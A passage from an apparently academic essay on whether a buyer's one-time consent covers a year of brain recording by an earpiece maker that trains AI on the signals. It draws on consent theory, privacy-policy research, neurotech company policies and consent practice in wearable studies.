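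*R v JA* does not settle whether the wearer's consent is valid. The majority was interpreting a sexual assault statute and did not deny that advance consent can be valid in other contexts. Recording someone's brain activity is also a much smaller intrusion than sex. And because the wearer is awake, the worry that she cannot revoke her consent is weaker.

The majority's concern about proof applies to her almost unchanged. She can't tell what the maker recorded, what it inferred or whether it kept to the terms, because the evidence is on the maker's servers. McLachlin had raised a further concern in her 1997 dissent in *R v Esau*, that a man who touches an unconscious woman cannot know whether she would revoke her earlier consent if she were awake, and therefore takes the risk that she will later say she did not consent. An earpiece maker also doesn't know whether a customer who has forgotten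 the recording would still allow it but, unlike the man, it could ask her at any time through the app.

### A state of mind or something a person does?

How long the wearer's consent lasts depends partly on what consent is. Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that it is a mental attitude, which can change what other people are permitted to do even if the person never communicates it. On this view, a buyer who presses "I agree" with no thought of permitting anything has not consented.

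If consent is an attitude, it can also end without anyone else knowing. Suppose in month seven the wearer hears a radio programme about AI training, thinks "I don't want them doing that with mine", but gets distracted before she changes the setting. Her consent seems to have ended at that point, and the maker has been wronging her since then without knowing it. But if she just stops thinking about the recording, her consent may well continue. People keep their beliefs and intentions while they sleep, and an attitude of permission can presumably last in the same way.

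A maker might also find this theory attractive because, if consent is a state of mind, an earpiece that detects states of mind could perhaps detect consent. Checking this way would require the maker to record her brain before it knew whether it was allowed to.

Other philosophers think that consent has to be communicated. *Advance research directives*, an article about agreeing to research ahead of time, draws on an account of consent as a declarative speech act, an utterance that changes people's relations to one another, such as resigning from a job. If A consents to something B wants to do, B may do it, and C no longer has any duty or right to stop B on A's behalf.

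A resignation takes effect when the employee hands it in, and it doesn't lapse if she stops thinking about it. If consent works similarly, the wearer's agreement stands until she tells the maker otherwise, and her objection in the kitchen doesn't withdraw it. This favours the maker in the later months, but she must still have communicated permission to record and train on day one, and pressing a button she had to press to hear her music is poor evidence that she did.

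### Authorisation, waiver and fair dealing

Autonomous authorisation, the fuller of Faden and Beauchamp's two senses of informed consent, is also an action. A person's later inattention can't undo an action she has already performed, so a real authorisation on day one would still be valid in month seven. But the standard for what she must understand on day one is high. If the wearer didn't substantially understand that a company would train a model on her reactions, she never authorised it, and monthly reminders that the earpiece records her would not change that.

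Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, instead describe consent as a communication by which a person waives rights, or sets aside obligations and prohibitions, in a controlled and specific way. They also argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better. Any rights the person doesn't waive remain in force, so the wearer can allow the maker to record her brain without allowing it to show the recordings to her employer.

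In her own article, O'Neill adds that people should be able to get more information and withdraw their consent easily, and should know that they can. A patient can't withdraw consent to having her appendix removed once it is out, but she can refuse further chemotherapy. Similarly, the wearer can stop future recording but may not be able to undo training that has already taken place.

O'Neill's conditions explain the wearer's situation better than the argument from unawareness. The wearer needs to remember that she gave consent in order to know that she can withdraw it. She doesn't need to notice each reading, just as the man with the newspaper subscription doesn't need to watch each delivery.

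O'Neill also gives the maker some support. In a discussion printed with the article, she said it seemed absurd to insist on specific consent for the use of anonymised data, and that generic consent with proper safeguards should cover later studies. A maker that removes names from its recordings might argue that generic consent is enough for it too. But O'Neill was talking about medical research. She argued that asking again would be unfeasible because many of the data are old, and that a great many people can benefit. A company with an app on its customers' phones can easily ask them again, and it is less clear that its next model will do as much good.

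Miller and Wertheimer's *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) presents the theory most favourable to the maker. They think the autonomous authorisation model demands too much, because it deprives investigators of fair notice of when they can treat a participant's consent as valid and threatens the reasonable limits on investigators' responsibility for what participants understand. They base the validity of consent on whether the parties have dealt fairly with each other. A maker that explained the training clearly, and had no sign that a customer had misunderstood, could then rely on her agreement even if she had misunderstood.

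But fairness also limits what the maker can do. If it knows that customers tend to forget they are being recorded, and removes reminders that might prevent this, it can't claim that it simply took their consent at face value. Miller and Wertheimer were also writing about research, where an ethics committee has usually judged the terms before anyone sees them, whereas an earpiece maker writes its own terms.

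### How far the agreement reaches

Even valid consent permits only some acts. *The Scope of Consent*, a handbook entry, gives the example of a woman who permits a man to enter her home. Her consent does not permit anyone else to enter, nor does it permit him to kiss her. The entry distinguishes what an act of consent permits from what the person had in mind when she gave it.

*The Permissive Intention Principle*, a chapter of a book by Dougherty, develops the idea that a person's consent covers whatever she intends to permit, in the sense of releasing the other party from a duty not to do it. The argument is that control over whether one consents has little value without control over what one consents to. On day one, the wearer probably pictured her commute and her desk, not a call from an oncologist. Her consent might still cover the call, because intentions can be general. Someone who tells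 a guest to eat anything in the fridge has permitted him to eat the cheese she forgot was there. The wearer may similarly have intended to permit recording whatever happened to her. But if she never thought about training a chatbot, it is harder to believe that she intended to help train one.

Dougherty (2021) argues in *The Scope of Consent* that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else behaves, and that its scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret that behaviour. The maker can therefore defend itself by pointing to evidence, without guessing at a customer's private intentions. But the evidence plausibly includes more than the terms. Suppose that clause 14 mentions AI training, while the box, the advertisements and the sign-up screen all present the earpiece as a way to improve concentration. Since the maker wrote all of these, it can hardly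 insist on the reading that suits it best. If there is real doubt about what a customer agreed to, the maker should ask her before it goes ahead. Neurable's separate request for consent to collect neural data leaves less doubt about the collection than a single button would.

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, gives a reason to care about inattention even when the maker does only what the wearer agreed to. Philosophers often value consent because it gives people control over what others may do to them. Healey calls this picture the "Gate Opener" and thinks it leaves out the value of people understanding together what is going on between them. The wearer and the maker may have had such an understanding on day one. By month seven, the maker is still using the wearer's reactions, while the wearer thinks of the earpiece as something that plays music.

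### The wearer who has changed

People can change a lot in a year. Suppose that by month ten the wearer has left her job in advertising to train as a therapist, and now thinks companies shouldn't build AI from people's feelings. She would not accept the terms if she saw them today.

A person who has agreed to be recorded can still withdraw her consent if she later remembers the recording. Consent doesn't bind her as a promise would. If she promises to help a friend move house, she owes him that help until he releases her, but agreeing to be recorded only gives permission and doesn't oblige her to provide a recording.

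People sometimes try to bind their later selves. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. Some psychiatric patients sign directives that ask doctors to treat them in a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. These arrangements make sense because the person expects her judgement to fail. Someone who buys an earpiece doesn't ask the maker to disregard her later objections, so the maker can't claim to be honouring such a request.

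The difficult case is the wearer who has changed her mind about AI training but has forgotten that she is contributing to it, and who would object if reminded. Her earlier consent is still her own, not a stranger's, because a change of career and opinion does not make her a different person. If it did, it would also release her from her mortgage.

More plausibly, the wearer's old permission is still hers but no longer serves much of its purpose. *The Idea of a "Standard View" of Informed Consent* discusses several proposed functions of consent, including keeping what happens to participants in line with their values, and argues that such functions ultimately protect autonomy. Consent based on values the wearer has given up no longer keeps what happens to her in line with her values, though it may still show that nobody deceived or coerced her on day one.

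An advance research directive lets a person who expects to develop dementia agree now to take part in research later, when she will no longer be able to decide. Researchers have good reason to rely on her earlier decision because she cannot make a new one by then. The wearer, by contrast, can still decide in month ten, so the maker has much less reason to rely on what she decided on day one.

Consent is further complicated if the earpiece itself helps to change her. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* deals with patients who agree to an experience that may alter who they are. An assistant that adjusts its conversation to a wearer's brain responses would probably affect her far less than a psychedelic drug, but it would influence her for months and might make her more comfortable with being recorded. If so, the maker couldn't treat her comfort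 in month ten as independent support for the choice she made on day one.

If she validly permitted the recording in month two, regretting it in month ten does not mean the maker wronged her by recording her before then. She can still want the recording to stop and the stored data deleted.

### Better arguments on both sides

A critic of the maker does best to give up the claim that people must notice what they have consented to. The protections in surgery suggest a more careful argument:

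1. If a person permits something open-ended by a party with no duty to put her interests first, her consent lasts only while she has a real chance to end it.
2. She has a real chance to end it only while she has standing knowledge of what the party is doing.
3. Some wearers lose their standing knowledge of the recording, or of its use in training.
4. From then on, their consent no longer covers it.

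This argument is not an objection to surgery, because an operation ends and the surgeon has a duty to the patient. It applies to wearers who forget, and research is needed to find out how many do.

The critic's argument is weakest where it claims that consent lapses when the person forgets she gave it. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour a car for as long as he needs it, then forgets that she did. Her forgetting does not make him a thief. But if he realises she has forgotten and avoids the subject so that he can keep the car, he is taking advantage of her. The critic may therefore have to settle for the slightly weaker conclusion that the maker can't go on relying on a customer's consent once it has good reason to think she has forgotten giving it.

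The maker's defenders can improve on the claim that a valid signature covers everything it names:

1. If a person understands a practice and freely permits it, the other party may continue until she withdraws her permission.
2. The maker described the recording and the training, and the wearer understood and freely permitted both.
3. She can still recall that she is enrolled, and she can easily stop.
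4. Her consent therefore covers recording that she doesn't notice.

This is a good argument for a wearer who could tell a friend in month seven what the earpiece records and why. She doesn't notice the recording, just as a newspaper subscriber doesn't notice a delivery made while he is at work. The maker can't use the argument for a customer who thinks the earpiece is only for music.

The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about a wearer who remembers, but they leave open who should bear the risk that she forgets. There are good reasons for the maker to bear it. The maker gains from the recordings, chose to make the device unobtrusive, and can send a reminder for almost nothing. Once the wearer has forgotten, only the maker can act, since she can't remind herself. A defender of the maker can reply that adults keep track of their own subscriptions and that constant reminders would be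 patronising. But a newspaper subscriber finds a newspaper on the doormat every morning and a charge on his bank statement, while the earpiece gives its wearer no sign that the maker is still training on her reactions.

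## Can a sign-up notice tell people what they are agreeing to?

The better argument for the earpiece's maker assumes that the wearer understood the recording and the training before she permitted them. The maker can't check this directly, and usually has only a published notice and a record that she pressed a button. Publishing terms and treating acceptance or continued use as permission is called notice-and-consent.

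American websites began posting privacy policies voluntarily in the late 1990s, according to *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, encouraged this and took action against companies that broke the promises in their policies. But no rule fixed what a policy had to contain, as McDonald and Cranor point out in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, so a company could reduce its risk of FTC action by promising little. American companies can often treat a customer who fails to opt out as having consented. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead requires a clear action, such as ticking a box. Solove prefers this but thinks it fails too, because people can tick a box without understanding what it permits.

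The economic case for notices is that customers can't otherwise see how a company treats their data. Used-car buyers have a similar problem, because the seller knows whether the car is sound and they don't, so good cars sell for too little and bad ones for too much. Notices describing each company's practices would let customers compare them, and careless companies would lose business, but only if customers read the notices.

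### How long the reading would take

McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 how much time Americans would spend if, once a year, they read the privacy policy of every website they visited. They multiplied the number of internet users by the number of sites each person visits and the time it takes to read a policy. Assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute, they calculated that the policies of the 75 most popular websites would take an average of 10 minutes each. They also timed 212 people as they skimmed policies and answered simple questions about them.

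The ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* puts the number of sites at 1,462 per person a year. Spending 10 minutes on each site's privacy policy would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure time at a quarter of the average wage and working time at twice the wage, and estimated the national cost at about $781 billion a year. Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, has said that even she doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

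The total reading time depends heavily on the number of sites. McDonald and Cranor's lower bound was 119 sites a year, whose policies would take only 20 hours to read. But Solove cites one report that policies are four times as long as they were 25 years ago, and another that the policies of the 20 most used mobile apps take 6 hours and 40 minutes to read, or 20 minutes each.

The earpiece's wearer can still be expected to read the terms of one expensive device. Buyers of connected devices often have to accept several documents, such as terms of use, a privacy policy, a warranty and a software licence. Reading five documents at 20 minutes each would take her less than two hours, which is little compared with 2,920 hours of recording. The estimate is a stronger objection to relying on notices for mouse tracking, since any of the 1,462 websites could do it.

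### The first-born child

People don't read much even when they have only one service to consider. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Sovern, a law professor who wrote about the experiment, says the participants were 543 undergraduates in a communications class. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child, and anyone still childless stayed bound until 2050. Another clause allowed the network to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers.

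The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% agreed to them. Slightly more (97%) agreed to the privacy policy, although CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children* reports that 74% of the students skipped reading it. Nearly all the students (98%) missed the planted clauses.

The 98% is stronger evidence than the 93%, because a student could have noticed the clause about the child, taken it for a joke and agreed anyway. The students also had little at stake in a network they had only just heard of. But those who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may have put them off, or suspicious people may both read more and refuse more.

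YFile, York University's news service, describes a similar test with 500 people aged 50 and over, rather than students. Most of them rushed through, and many agreed to the privacy policy without opening it.

In a more recent field experiment, *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the banners that ask people to accept cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. When the design didn't push them either way, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. When some options took extra clicks to reach, people shifted strongly towards the easier ones. The earpiece's maker therefore can't infer much from a high acceptance rate, because the design of its own sign-up screen affects that rate.

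### Short notices and full ones

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that shortening notices runs into a "transparency paradox". A simple notice leaves out the details that determine how a practice will affect people, but a notice that includes them would confuse even sophisticated readers.

A simple notice for the earpiece might read "We use your brain activity to improve our products." This is easy to understand, but the wearer couldn't learn from it that the maker infers which answers she liked and trains a chatbot on the result. To follow a complete notice, she would need to know some machine learning, because it would have to explain the decoder, its error rate, the reward model, how recordings are stored, which companies receive them and what those companies may do with them.

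Experiments on simpler notices have been discouraging. Solove describes a study by Omri Ben-Shahar and colleagues in which simplifying privacy notices had essentially no effect on people's understanding or their willingness to disclose information. McDonald led another study that compared several formats, including a standardised short form, and people couldn't reliably understand a company's practices from any of them. The GDPR requires clear and plain language, but a comparison of policies from before and after it took effect found "scant" improvement in readability.

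A privacy policy can also mislead people merely by existing. In a Pew survey that Solove cites, 52% of people wrongly thought that having a policy means the company keeps all the information it collects confidential.

A short notice may still be useful despite the paradox. "We train AI on your brain's reactions to what you hear" takes two seconds to read and contains the fact most likely to surprise the wearer. A layered notice could put that sentence first and link to the details. This might be enough on Millum and Bromwich's undemanding view of what consent requires, provided the maker disclosed the rest properly. But she wouldn't learn from the notice how likely the recordings are to harm her, which Solove thinks people most need to know.

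### From rating answers to detecting depression

A wearer with enough patience and education could overcome the difficulties described so far. Suppose the maker explains in its notice that it records a wearer's brain activity to find out which of its assistant's answers she prefers. She reads every word, learns how reward models work, and agrees. The maker uses the recordings as promised and keeps them in case it needs to retrain its decoder.

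A year later, the maker asks 2,000 other customers to fill in a questionnaire about depression. Its engineers train a classifier to predict the scores from these customers' recordings, then run it on all customers' recordings. The maker now has an estimate of whether the wearer was depressed last spring, although it has collected nothing new from her.

The example is invented, and a signal that is good enough for rating answers may be useless for detecting depression. But Barocas and Nissenbaum describe how Target did something similar with shopping records. It looked for distinctive patterns in the purchases of the few customers who had used its baby shower registry, then searched for the same patterns in other customers' records to find those who were probably pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that companies may be able to infer medical conditions this way without seeing a medical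 file.

The classifier could do harm even if it was often wrong. Suppose that 5% of the maker's 100,000 customers are depressed, and that the classifier flags 70% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It would flag 13,000 people, of whom 3,500 would be depressed. When a developer trains a chatbot on many people's reactions, errors about individuals can partly cancel out, but the classifier's errors could still harm the 9,500 customers it wrongly flags, especially if the maker's assistant starts treating them differently.

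The maker could not have described the classifier on day one, because it had not planned to build one and may not have known that it could. It could have added "and for health-related purposes" to the notice, but that would have covered the classifier and many other uses without telling her about any of them. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that advance notice is impossible when the value of data lies in uses nobody has thought of yet.

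That conclusion holds for open-ended notices but not for all notices. The maker could have promised to use the recordings only for rating answers and to delete them after 30 days. That promise is short and complete, and she could rely on it without predicting what engineers will invent, because it rules out any other use. The maker's actual notice named only the rating of answers, so the depression analysis went beyond what she had permitted, much as removing organs went beyond what the parents at Alder Hey had permitted.

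A promise of this kind protects people only if the company cannot rewrite it. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. He compares agreeing to such terms to signing a blank cheque. However, the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes found it unlawful for a company to apply a new policy to data it already holds. As written, Neurable's terms avoid the problem by ruling out any wider use of neural data without separate consent.

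### Other data and other people

Solove objects more broadly that much of the harm comes from combining data, so nobody can judge the risk of handing over one piece of it. He imagines a shopper who lets a retailer track her browsing in return for a 10% discount. She isn't planning to buy anything embarrassing, so the risk seems low. To judge it properly, she would need to know what the retailer's algorithm does, what other data the retailer feeds into it and what patterns it finds among other customers.

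The wearer has the same difficulty. Combined with her calendar and location, her brain recordings might show that she becomes distressed whenever her manager calls, or that she has been anxious since visiting a clinic. The earpiece's maker, the calendar app and the phone company can each describe their own practices accurately, and she can read all three notices without learning what the combined data could reveal.

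Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years but still calls his own privacy decisions "a wild guess". To do better, he says, he would have to interview a company's privacy officer, question its engineers, read its contracts and examine the data it uses to train its algorithms. Few people would do this for a pair of headphones, and no company would allow them this kind of access.

People who can't predict the harm have a reason to avoid committing themselves. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, reports an experiment that put prices on precommitment and flexibility in privacy choices and found that people valued flexibility more. A wearer who agrees once to a year of recording has that flexibility only if she remembers that she can stop.

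Even refusing may not protect her. In the depression example, 2,000 customers filled in the questionnaire, and the maker could draw conclusions from their answers about the other 98,000. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority". Once the people who consent form a representative sample, a company can infer what the others would not tell it.

### Reactions that nobody chose to give

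Most of these criticisms come from writers who had websites and shops in mind. Some have more force when the data are involuntary reactions.

The biggest difference is in what people know about their own disclosures. Someone who types a search knows what she typed, but the wearer doesn't know what her brain activity contained. The wearer therefore needs more from a notice than the searcher does, because it may be her only source of information about what she gives away, including any reactions the assistant provokes on purpose.

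People who disclose things deliberately also have occasions to reconsider. Solove discusses a US law that used to require a person's written consent each time a company disclosed which video she had watched. Netflix wanted to let customers share their viewing automatically on social media, and in 2012 Congress changed the law so that one consent could cover up to two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people think harder about a particular film than about all the films they might ever watch. But even with a blanket consent, a Netflix customer chooses each film and may remember then that her friends will see it. The wearer has no similar moment, because she doesn't choose her reactions.

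People whose brain activity is recorded can't foresee everything that might be inferred from it. This is a serious problem, but Target's customers faced it too, even though they chose every item they bought. The danger of combining data is much the same whether or not people gave the data on purpose. The problem may still be worse for someone wearing a brain-recording device, because the stored raw signal may contain patterns that nobody yet knows how to read, while a shopping record is a list of purchases.

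For now, the tyranny of the minority is a weaker objection to brain recording than to shopping data. The maker can't classify the brain activity of someone who never wears a sensor, and the decoders that Santaniello and colleagues tested did little better than chance on new people. But a website can record everyone's mouse movements. If a few volunteers wore EEG caps while they browsed, a developer might learn which mouse movements go with which reactions and apply the results to visitors who had never heard of the study.

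Getting people to read a privacy policy is no harder when it covers involuntary signals. A policy about brain activity takes no longer to read than one about shopping, and a buyer may well give more attention to a $499 device that measures her brain activity than to a cookie banner.

### What neurotechnology companies put in their policies

Someone who read a sign-up notice would often find little information in it. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, a review for the Neurorights Foundation, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) examined the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold neurotechnology to the public online. The foundation campaigns for legal protection of brain data.

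| What the company's documents provide | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A relevant privacy policy that buyers can see before purchase | 22 |
| Permission to share personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| A right to withdraw consent, at least in some circumstances | 16 |
| A right to have data deleted | 14 |
| An explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| A commitment to notify customers meaningfully of changes | 10 |
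| An explicit effort to minimise the data collected | 4 |
| A statement that the company doesn't sell data | 4 |

Genser and colleagues overstate some of these results. They say that 29 of the 30 companies can share data with third parties, but this includes nine whose policies are unclear. They also say that 60% of the companies give no information about how they handle neural data, but the count is 17 of 30, or 57%. They studied the companies' documents rather than their behaviour, and a company with a poor policy may still treat its recordings carefully.

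An unclear policy still fails a buyer who is trying to give informed consent, whatever the company does in private. Eight of the 30 companies had policies that covered only their websites, so reading them would have told customers nothing about what happened to their brain recordings. Most buyers could not fill the gaps by asking, either. All 30 companies offered a way to get in touch, but only 11 replied when the reviewers tried it.

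The Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril* counts 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 in 2014, so the 30 in the review were a minority of the field. Two years later, the problems seem to persist. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026), which describes an effort to catalogue devices sold without a prescription, calls the wellness apps' privacy policies ambiguous and says the companies reserve rights to secondary use, meaning use for purposes beyond the original one. It gives no counts, so it can't show whether policies have improved on average.

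### A right not to know

*Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2023) defends people who press "I agree" without reading, using an idea from medical ethics, the right not to know. A patient may refuse an operation that would help him, so he may surely refuse information, which usually matters less. For example, a Jehovah's Witness might ask his doctor to do everything possible but not to tell him whether that includes a blood transfusion. If the doctor gives him one, he can't complain that he never consented. Chomanski and Lauwaert think an internet user who could open the privacy policy but chooses not to is in a similar position.

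They also argue that such a choice can be reasonable. People buy a book at the airport without studying the reviews, and join a rugby team without looking up the injury statistics. Information takes time to acquire, and at some point more of it isn't worth the trouble. Critics use McDonald and Cranor's $781 billion figure to show that notice-and-consent is unworkable, but in this argument it is a good reason for not reading.

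This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks consent requires full information, since nobody has full information about a job or a marriage. But the defence works only if people already know the most important facts, because otherwise they can't decide sensibly what to ignore. Chomanski and Lauwaert accept this and cite surveys to show that internet users do know them. In one, 91% of Americans believed that companies were tracking at least some of what they did online or on their phones. In another, 89% of respondents knew that Google collects personal information about its users, and 81% knew it does so to target advertisements.

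These surveys don't show what the buyer of an earpiece knows. A Google user can guess that Google keeps her searches because she typed them into its website, but few people have similar experience with a device that infers approval from brain activity. The Jehovah's Witness who asks the doctor not to mention transfusions knows that they exist, whereas a buyer who has never imagined that an earpiece could detect her reactions hasn't chosen to remain ignorant of it. Chomanski and Lauwaert's defence would apply to her much better if the box were labelled "trains AI on your brain activity" in large letters and she skipped the details.

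### When a click should count

The defence seems right about only some clicks, and Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, offer a way to tell which. They think digital consent is most valid when people rarely have to choose, can vividly imagine the possible harm, and have an incentive to take the choice seriously. The consent becomes more suspect the further a case departs from these conditions.

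Setting up an earpiece satisfies the first condition, since people rarely buy one. It does poorly on the second, because a buyer can picture a thief with her credit card number much more easily than a company with a year of her reactions. She also has little incentive to think the choice through, since she has just paid for the earpiece and wants to hear her music, while any harm the recordings might do her is far in the future. A maker could help by giving a concrete example of what it might infer, or by asking for consent to training a week later, when she isn't waiting to use the device.

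Solove doubts that such improvements can make most privacy consent meaningful. He also thinks they carry a danger, because a company with a clear record of consent may feel entitled to do more with the data. He would have the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between consent and its absence. Murky consent would give a company only a weak licence to use data, subject to four duties:

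- The company must ask in a way that suits the risk, and without manipulation. For high risks, this might include warnings and steps that slow people down.
- It must not use the data in ways that defy people's reasonable expectations.
- It must put their interests before its own.
- It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

The duty about expectations applies directly to the earpiece. As an example of an unexpected use, Solove describes a company that adds a line to its privacy notice so it can train AI on its customers' data. If customers don't reasonably expect the training, that line would not be enough, even if they had ticked a box. The duty to put people's interests first would give the wearer protection similar to a surgical patient's.

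Both duties have weaknesses. One depends on what people expect, so if enough companies train AI on their customers' reactions, people will come to expect it and the duty will protect them less. The duty of loyalty is hard to apply to training that mainly benefits the maker. Depending on how strictly courts read it, it could rule out nearly all such training or very little. Solove would leave these questions to be settled case by case, and he welcomes the uncertainty because he wants companies to be nervous about using personal data.

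Frischmann and Rajtmajer argue in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* that the law should recognise consent only where it really exists. Under their standard of "demonstrably informed consent", a company that designs a consent process would have to produce reliable evidence that the consent is informed. The earpiece's maker might ask a buyer what the company will do with her recordings besides showing her a focus score. If she answered "nothing", the company would explain again or leave her out of the training. This test would identify customers who think the earpiece is only for music, but it wouldn't help them foresee the depression classifier.

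Bietti (2019) argues in *Consent as a Free Pass* that notice-and-consent burdens people with decisions they can't meaningfully make, puts platforms' profits above people's basic rights, and makes alternatives harder to consider. The last claim is plausible, because if an AI's maker can answer every complaint by saying that users clicked "agree", nobody has to ask whether it should be recording them at all.

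Yet replacing people's choices with rules has drawbacks too. In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) call consent indispensable to a liberal legal order, even as they describe growing doubts about whether it works. Solove himself opposes letting the government decide how everyone may share data, because some people gladly trade theirs for a discount or a free service, and respecting them means allowing some unwise choices. A wearer who has suffered from depression might want the maker to screen her recordings and warn her of a relapse. She could fairly call a law against all such analysis paternalistic, because it would override her considered wish in order to protect her.

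She would have much less to complain about if the law only required the maker to ask her separately and check that she understood. A rule that unread terms don't authorise depression screening doesn't override anyone's decision, because people who never noticed the clause made no decision about the screening.

Chomanski and Lauwaert might still object to the check, since they suggest that forcing customers to answer comprehension questions before they can agree could violate the right not to know. This is a fair worry about a quiz on every website, but the check is a single half-minute question about a device that records someone's brain all year. If the maker allows it, a buyer who would rather not answer could skip the question and use the earpiece for music, with the training switched off.

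## What has research with wearables and phones shown about consent over time?

Psychologists and psychiatrists have recorded people through phones, wristbands and small cameras for years, and they face nearly the same problem as the earpiece's maker. A participant agrees on the first day, and the sensors then run for weeks or months while she thinks about other things. But these researchers work under rules that a headphone company can mostly ignore, and some have looked for ways to keep participants informed after the first day.

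### What research ethics adds to an agreement

In the United States, those rules rest on the Belmont Report, a response to unethical research. Pisani, Wyman and colleagues (2016), in *Human Subjects Protection and Technology in Prevention Science*, describe its three principles. Respect for persons means honouring people's decisions and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means doing as much good and as little harm as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Before a study begins, an ethics committee called an institutional review board checks the plan against these principles.

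If the earpiece's maker had to work this way, the wearer's "I agree" would not be enough on its own. A committee with no stake in the product could reject the plan as too risky, even if every customer were willing to sign. The wearer could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The maker would also have to make sure she understood what she was agreeing to, because Pisani and colleagues regard "understood consent" as the goal and informing people as only a step towards it.

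Writers on research ethics also tend to treat consent as continuing throughout a study. Jacobson and colleagues recommend that participants revisit the terms repeatedly. *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* (2026) describes consent as "an ongoing relationship", because the implications of the recording can change as a patient's symptoms do. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* (2026) adds that participants should know whether researchers will train models on their data and whether commercial partners are involved.

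A study of stress-detecting wearables in Dutch nursing homes, *Using a Transdisciplinary Approach in Learning Communities for Designing Wearable Stress Management* (2026), took this idea furthest. Residents with dementia could not consent for themselves, so their representatives did. A caregiver who knew each resident then helped put the device on and take it off, and watched for distress or resistance, which the researchers would have treated as withdrawal. Every fitting gave the resident a chance to refuse without words. The earpiece's wearer also puts her device on each day, but to hear music, and nobody checks whether she minds the recording.

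*The Google Health Digital Well-Being Study* (McDuff, Barakat and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most careful consent procedures, used in a four-week study by Google and the University of Oregon of how phone use affects well-being. An app records phone use, movement and location, and participants can add heart rate and sleep data from a Fitbit wristband. Before enrolling, they read a summary and take an eight-question quiz on topics such as the risks, the data collected and who can see it. They must answer every question correctly to join. They then grant access to each type of data separately, so agreeing to share activity data does not also share their location.

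The researchers also limited what data the app could collect. It records that someone is at "home" or "work" but not the coordinates, and it logs categories of apps by the hour but not their names. Participants who leave can have all or part of their data removed, and those who stay can have data from any period removed by giving the dates and times. The university's review board and several teams inside Google approved the plan, and outside mental health experts commented on it.

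By March 2023, 4,182 people had enrolled, so these steps did not prevent recruitment. The researchers also planned to train neural networks on the data, which makes the study more like the earpiece case. A company that sells a recording device could copy most of the procedure.

The quiz has limits, though. In *Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes*, a four-week phone study, 37 older adults averaged 97% on a similar test. The most common mistake, made by five of them, was thinking that using the app would improve their cognitive functioning. A buyer could easily make the same kind of mistake about an earpiece by assuming that a company records her brain activity mainly for her benefit. People with more education also scored higher, so a maker that required a perfect score might exclude the customers who most needed a better explanation. A quiz on the first day also can't measure what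 people will remember in month seven.

### Do people forget that they are taking part?

McDuff and colleagues' app sends participants a notification every day because, even after passing the quiz, people "may easily forget" that they have enrolled. The study lasts only 28 days, and participants also answer a question about their mood each morning. The maker of an earpiece that people wear for a year has more reason to worry that they will forget.

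Researchers who use wearable cameras have the same concern. *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults* (2025) warns that the camera is so light and discreet that people may forget they are wearing it. But these are expectations, and neither protocol reports how many people forgot.

Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, measured participants' awareness of the recorder, an iPod clipped to their clothes that saves 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes during the day. After three days, 72 students rated how aware of it they had generally been, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was only 3.0, even though the students had to charge the device every night and wear a large badge about the recording.

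That rating is about moment-to-moment awareness, and three days is too short to test standing knowledge. To find out how many people lose standing knowledge over months, a researcher could ask randomly chosen participants in month seven what their device records.

Zhang, Pratap and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, analysed data from 614 people in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands who had a history of depression. They wore a Fitbit, ran a sensing app on their phones and answered surveys every two weeks. After 43 weeks, 54.6% were still answering surveys, while 67.6% were still supplying Fitbit data.

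Zhang and colleagues also grouped participants by how steadily they supplied each kind of data. The 204 people in the group that engaged least with the surveys typically completed four, or about eight weeks' worth. Yet 91 of them (44.6%) were among the steadiest suppliers of Fitbit data, which they provided for an average of 42 weeks.

These 91 people could have taken the wristband off, but keeping it on doesn't show that they were still consenting, because they had other reasons to wear it. The Fitbit app showed them their own sleep and activity, the researchers let them keep the device afterwards, and they could earn £5 or €10 for a clinical assessment every three months. Someone who wears a Fitbit to count her steps supplies the same data as someone who wants to help depression research. Likewise, the earpiece's wearer supplies the same data whether she approves of the training or only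 likes the sound.

The numbers also don't show that these people had forgotten or changed their minds. Surveys take effort, and the people who answered the fewest had more severe depression when they joined. Some may have been glad to help in the one way that took no effort. The research team had also contacted members of this group a median of five times, so most of them probably knew that they were still in a study. Earpiece customers would hear from the maker only if it decided to contact them.

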